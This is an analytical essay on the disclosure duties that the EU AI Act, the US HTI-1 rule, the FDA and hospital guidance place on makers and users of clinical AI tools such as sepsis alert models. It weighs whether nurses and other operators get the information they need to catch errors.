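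Article 13 requires makers to inform the organisation, not each employee. Article 26 then requires the organisation to train its overseers. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 4.

Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this covers only workers who will be *subject to* the system. In a European hospital, it could cover nurses whose shifts an AI tool assigns based on their behaviour or personal traits. It would probably not cover nurses who receive sepsis alerts, because the model assesses the patient. The notice protects workers from being managed by software without their knowledge, and only incidentally helps operators catch errors.

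A bedside nurse may not count as an overseer either. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity for which organisations must choose and train particular people. In their example of AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans, radiologists and emergency doctors use the tool, while a senior radiologist audits decisions and a safety officer watches for declining accuracy. A hospital that divided the work this way might train the senior radiologist and safety officer under Article 26, and the tool's users only under the more general duty in Article 4.

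The EU has since changed that general duty and postponed the others through its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, which generally include medical devices. Articles 13, 14 and 26 therefore do not yet bind the maker of a sepsis model or the hospital that uses it.

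Article 4 of the EU AI Act began requiring companies to ensure AI literacy in February 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing that requirement with encouragement from governments and the Commission. Employers need to check the amended article before relying on a description of the 2024 version. The difference between a duty and encouragement matters for operators who are not formal overseers, because they may have no other right to training under the Act.

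### Source attributes in US health records

The closest US equivalent to Article 13 for hospital software is HTI-1, a 2024 rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A developer that breaks the rule can lose its certification, and hospitals need certified records to avoid Medicare payment cuts.

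HTI-1 took effect on 11 March 2024, and developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. They must provide "source attributes", which are facts about how a decision support tool was built, tested and meant to be used. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that hospitals can use these attributes to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

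The longest list applies to "predictive" decision support. Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers decision-support technology based on models that "derive relationships from training data". Its examples include software that predicts whether a patient is at risk of sepsis. Both versions of the Epic Sepsis Model fit this definition, but the Braden scale and the unknown queue would not, because neither was derived from training data.

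Hospitals can also add tools that the health record's developer did not supply. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that HTI-1 has different rules for these tools, even when their output reaches clinicians through the health record. The record must have a place to store the tools' source attributes, but its developer does not have to obtain that information. Two alerts could therefore look alike on a nurse's screen when only one has a completed description.

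### What a nurse would learn about a sepsis alert

The table applies HTI-1 to an imagined sepsis model. The headings come from the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) by HIMSS, a health technology association, and the contents are invented.

| Source attribute | What the document states | What the nurse could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes | The score can change soon after someone enters a new reading |
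| Intended use | Helping staff choose which adult inpatients to examine | The alert is a reason to look at the patient, not a diagnosis |
| Out-of-scope use | Children, and the first hour of any visit | A new patient without an alert may still have sepsis |
| Training and test data | 300,000 stays at four large city hospitals | The model may be less accurate in a small rural hospital |
| Use of demographic data | Includes age | Two patients with the same readings may get different scores |

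The third row is the most useful, because it warns of a failure that produces no sign.

The nurse would still not necessarily learn these facts about the alert:

- what score triggers it on this ward
- how many of the ward's alerts are false
- whether someone has silenced repeat alerts
- whom to call if it seems to be malfunctioning

HTI-1 includes an entry for how accurate the tool is on local data, but if nobody has measured this, the entry can be marked as unavailable. The other facts depend on choices the hospital makes after installation, so a vendor's general description cannot supply them.

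The nurse may also be unable to open the document. HIMSS says end users can reach a plain-language description by "direct display, drill down, or link out", but the regulation requires access to the source attributes only for "a limited set of identified users". *Decision support interventions* (2025), ONC's official explanation of the requirement, uses the same phrase for the people who must be able to activate a tool. The developer would still comply if a hospital gave access only to its AI committee.

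This arrangement makes some sense, because a committee can compare the training data with the hospital's own patients, which a nurse with six patients has no time to do. But if the committee discovers the limitation on the first hour and doesn't tell the triage nurses, the discovery helps nobody in the emergency department.

### The proposal to remove the requirement

ONC's later proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), would remove these requirements for AI. It would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would end the requirements for AI "model cards", another name for the source attributes of predictive tools. The agency says it aims to reduce costs and other burdens on developers and healthcare providers.

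ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposed rule in late August 2026. HTI-1 continues to apply until a final rule takes effect. If ONC adopts the change as proposed, a hospital could still ask for the same information when it buys a tool. A large hospital system might get it by requiring it in the contract, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for.

### Labels and guidance from other organisations

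The FDA regulates some decision support software as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software for clinicians falls outside the agency's authority only if it meets several conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. A January 2026 revision relaxed the agency's approach to some tools that offer a single recommendation, but the agency could not drop the independent review condition because Congress wrote it into the law.

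If a tool is a medical device, its maker must supply labelling that includes directions for use, known hazards and precautions, or it can face enforcement for misbranding. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that labelling for AI devices state that the device uses AI and explain its inputs, outputs, performance and limitations. The FDA's rules do not generally require a hospital to show the labelling to everyone whose work the device affects, so a radiologist reading a reconstructed scan may never see the scanner's manual.

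In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance for employers called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. Its seven elements include training, governance, monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. Under the guidance, hospitals should train staff for their particular roles and tell them where to find information about the AI tools they use. This is closer than HTI-1 to what a bedside nurse needs, but it is voluntary, and a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

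Sendak and colleagues (2020) at Duke University had already designed a one-page label for clinicians with the main facts about Duke's own sepsis model. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* describes the label, which resembles the information sheet that comes with a drug. It gives the model's purpose, how it works, how accurate it was in testing, directions for use and warnings about when not to use it. Because the hospital wrote the label for its own model, it could include local instructions that a national vendor would not know. The paper did not test whether clinicians with the label caught more errors.

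### How complete the documents are and whether anyone reads them

Reviews of public documentation have found large gaps. Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the documentation for 14 AI radiology products approved for sale in Europe. The median product's documentation contained 29% of the information they looked for, and the best contained 61%.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries of 691 AI devices. About 47% did not describe the study design, 53% omitted the size of the training sample, and 96% left out demographic information. Hospitals may receive fuller manuals, so these figures do not measure what customers know. But the omissions limit what clinicians can find out independently and what hospitals can compare before contacting a vendor.

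There is much less evidence on whether clinicians read such documents. A record that someone opened a page is also a poor measure of what they know, as the dispute over Ethiopian Airlines' electronic bulletins showed. A hospital could learn more by asking nurses a few questions about the alert, such as whether it works during a patient's first hour, and comparing their answers with the vendor's description.

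### The case for lighter duties

Disclosure rules burden every developer, including small ones, but they help only if somebody uses the information. A hospital that never looks at the source attributes gets no protection from them. A legally required list also encourages companies to write cautious, general entries such as "performance may vary between populations", which can satisfy the rule without helping a nurse decide anything.

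The FAA's proposal would require manufacturers to label certain information "safety critical." The agency expects the extra cost to be minimal because manufacturers already submit most of this information. For the same reason, the label may not change much unless it leads FAA staff to notice what they previously overlooked.

Stronger duties can also harm the operators they are meant to help. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so. An employer that can show a nurse was trained may find it easier to blame the nurse for missing an error. That could delay any fixes the software also needs, such as a clearer display or a way to switch it off.

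### The case for stronger duties

Customers cannot negotiate for information they do not know exists. Airlines could not have asked Boeing for a page on MCAS before they had heard of it, and the VA could not have trained staff on the unknown queue if it did not know the queue existed. The maker knows about the function and has commercial reasons not to disclose it, so leaving disclosure to the market works worst for the systems that operators know least about.

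Operators also need specific information to use their limited time well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants preferred other approaches, such as using what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for undeserved points. They also asked for a clear account of their responsibilities and more insight into how the AI reached its decisions. The workshops were small and did not measure whether such information improves error detection, but nurses and radiologists face the same problem of deciding where to look.

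The objection that nobody reads the documents is strongest against rules that get information only to the regulator or the purchasing committee, as HTI-1 largely does. It is a weaker reason to abolish those rules, because a hospital with no description of a model cannot write a one-line warning for its nurses or design an exercise around the model's known failures. It would be better to keep a short list of required facts and also require that operators be given the ones they can act on. For the sepsis model, the screen could show when the score is not yet valid.

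Regulators could also make companies check that operators understand the message. The FDA already recommends that makers of many medical devices test them with at least 15 people from each main group of users. If a proportion p of users would misunderstand a label, the probability that at least one of n test users does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test with 15 nurses has a 96% chance of revealing a misunderstanding that affects one nurse in five, and a 79% chance of revealing one that affects one in ten. The test takes a few days of nurses' time for each tool. Unlike a completed list of attributes, it can reveal that a label does not work before a hospital relies on it.
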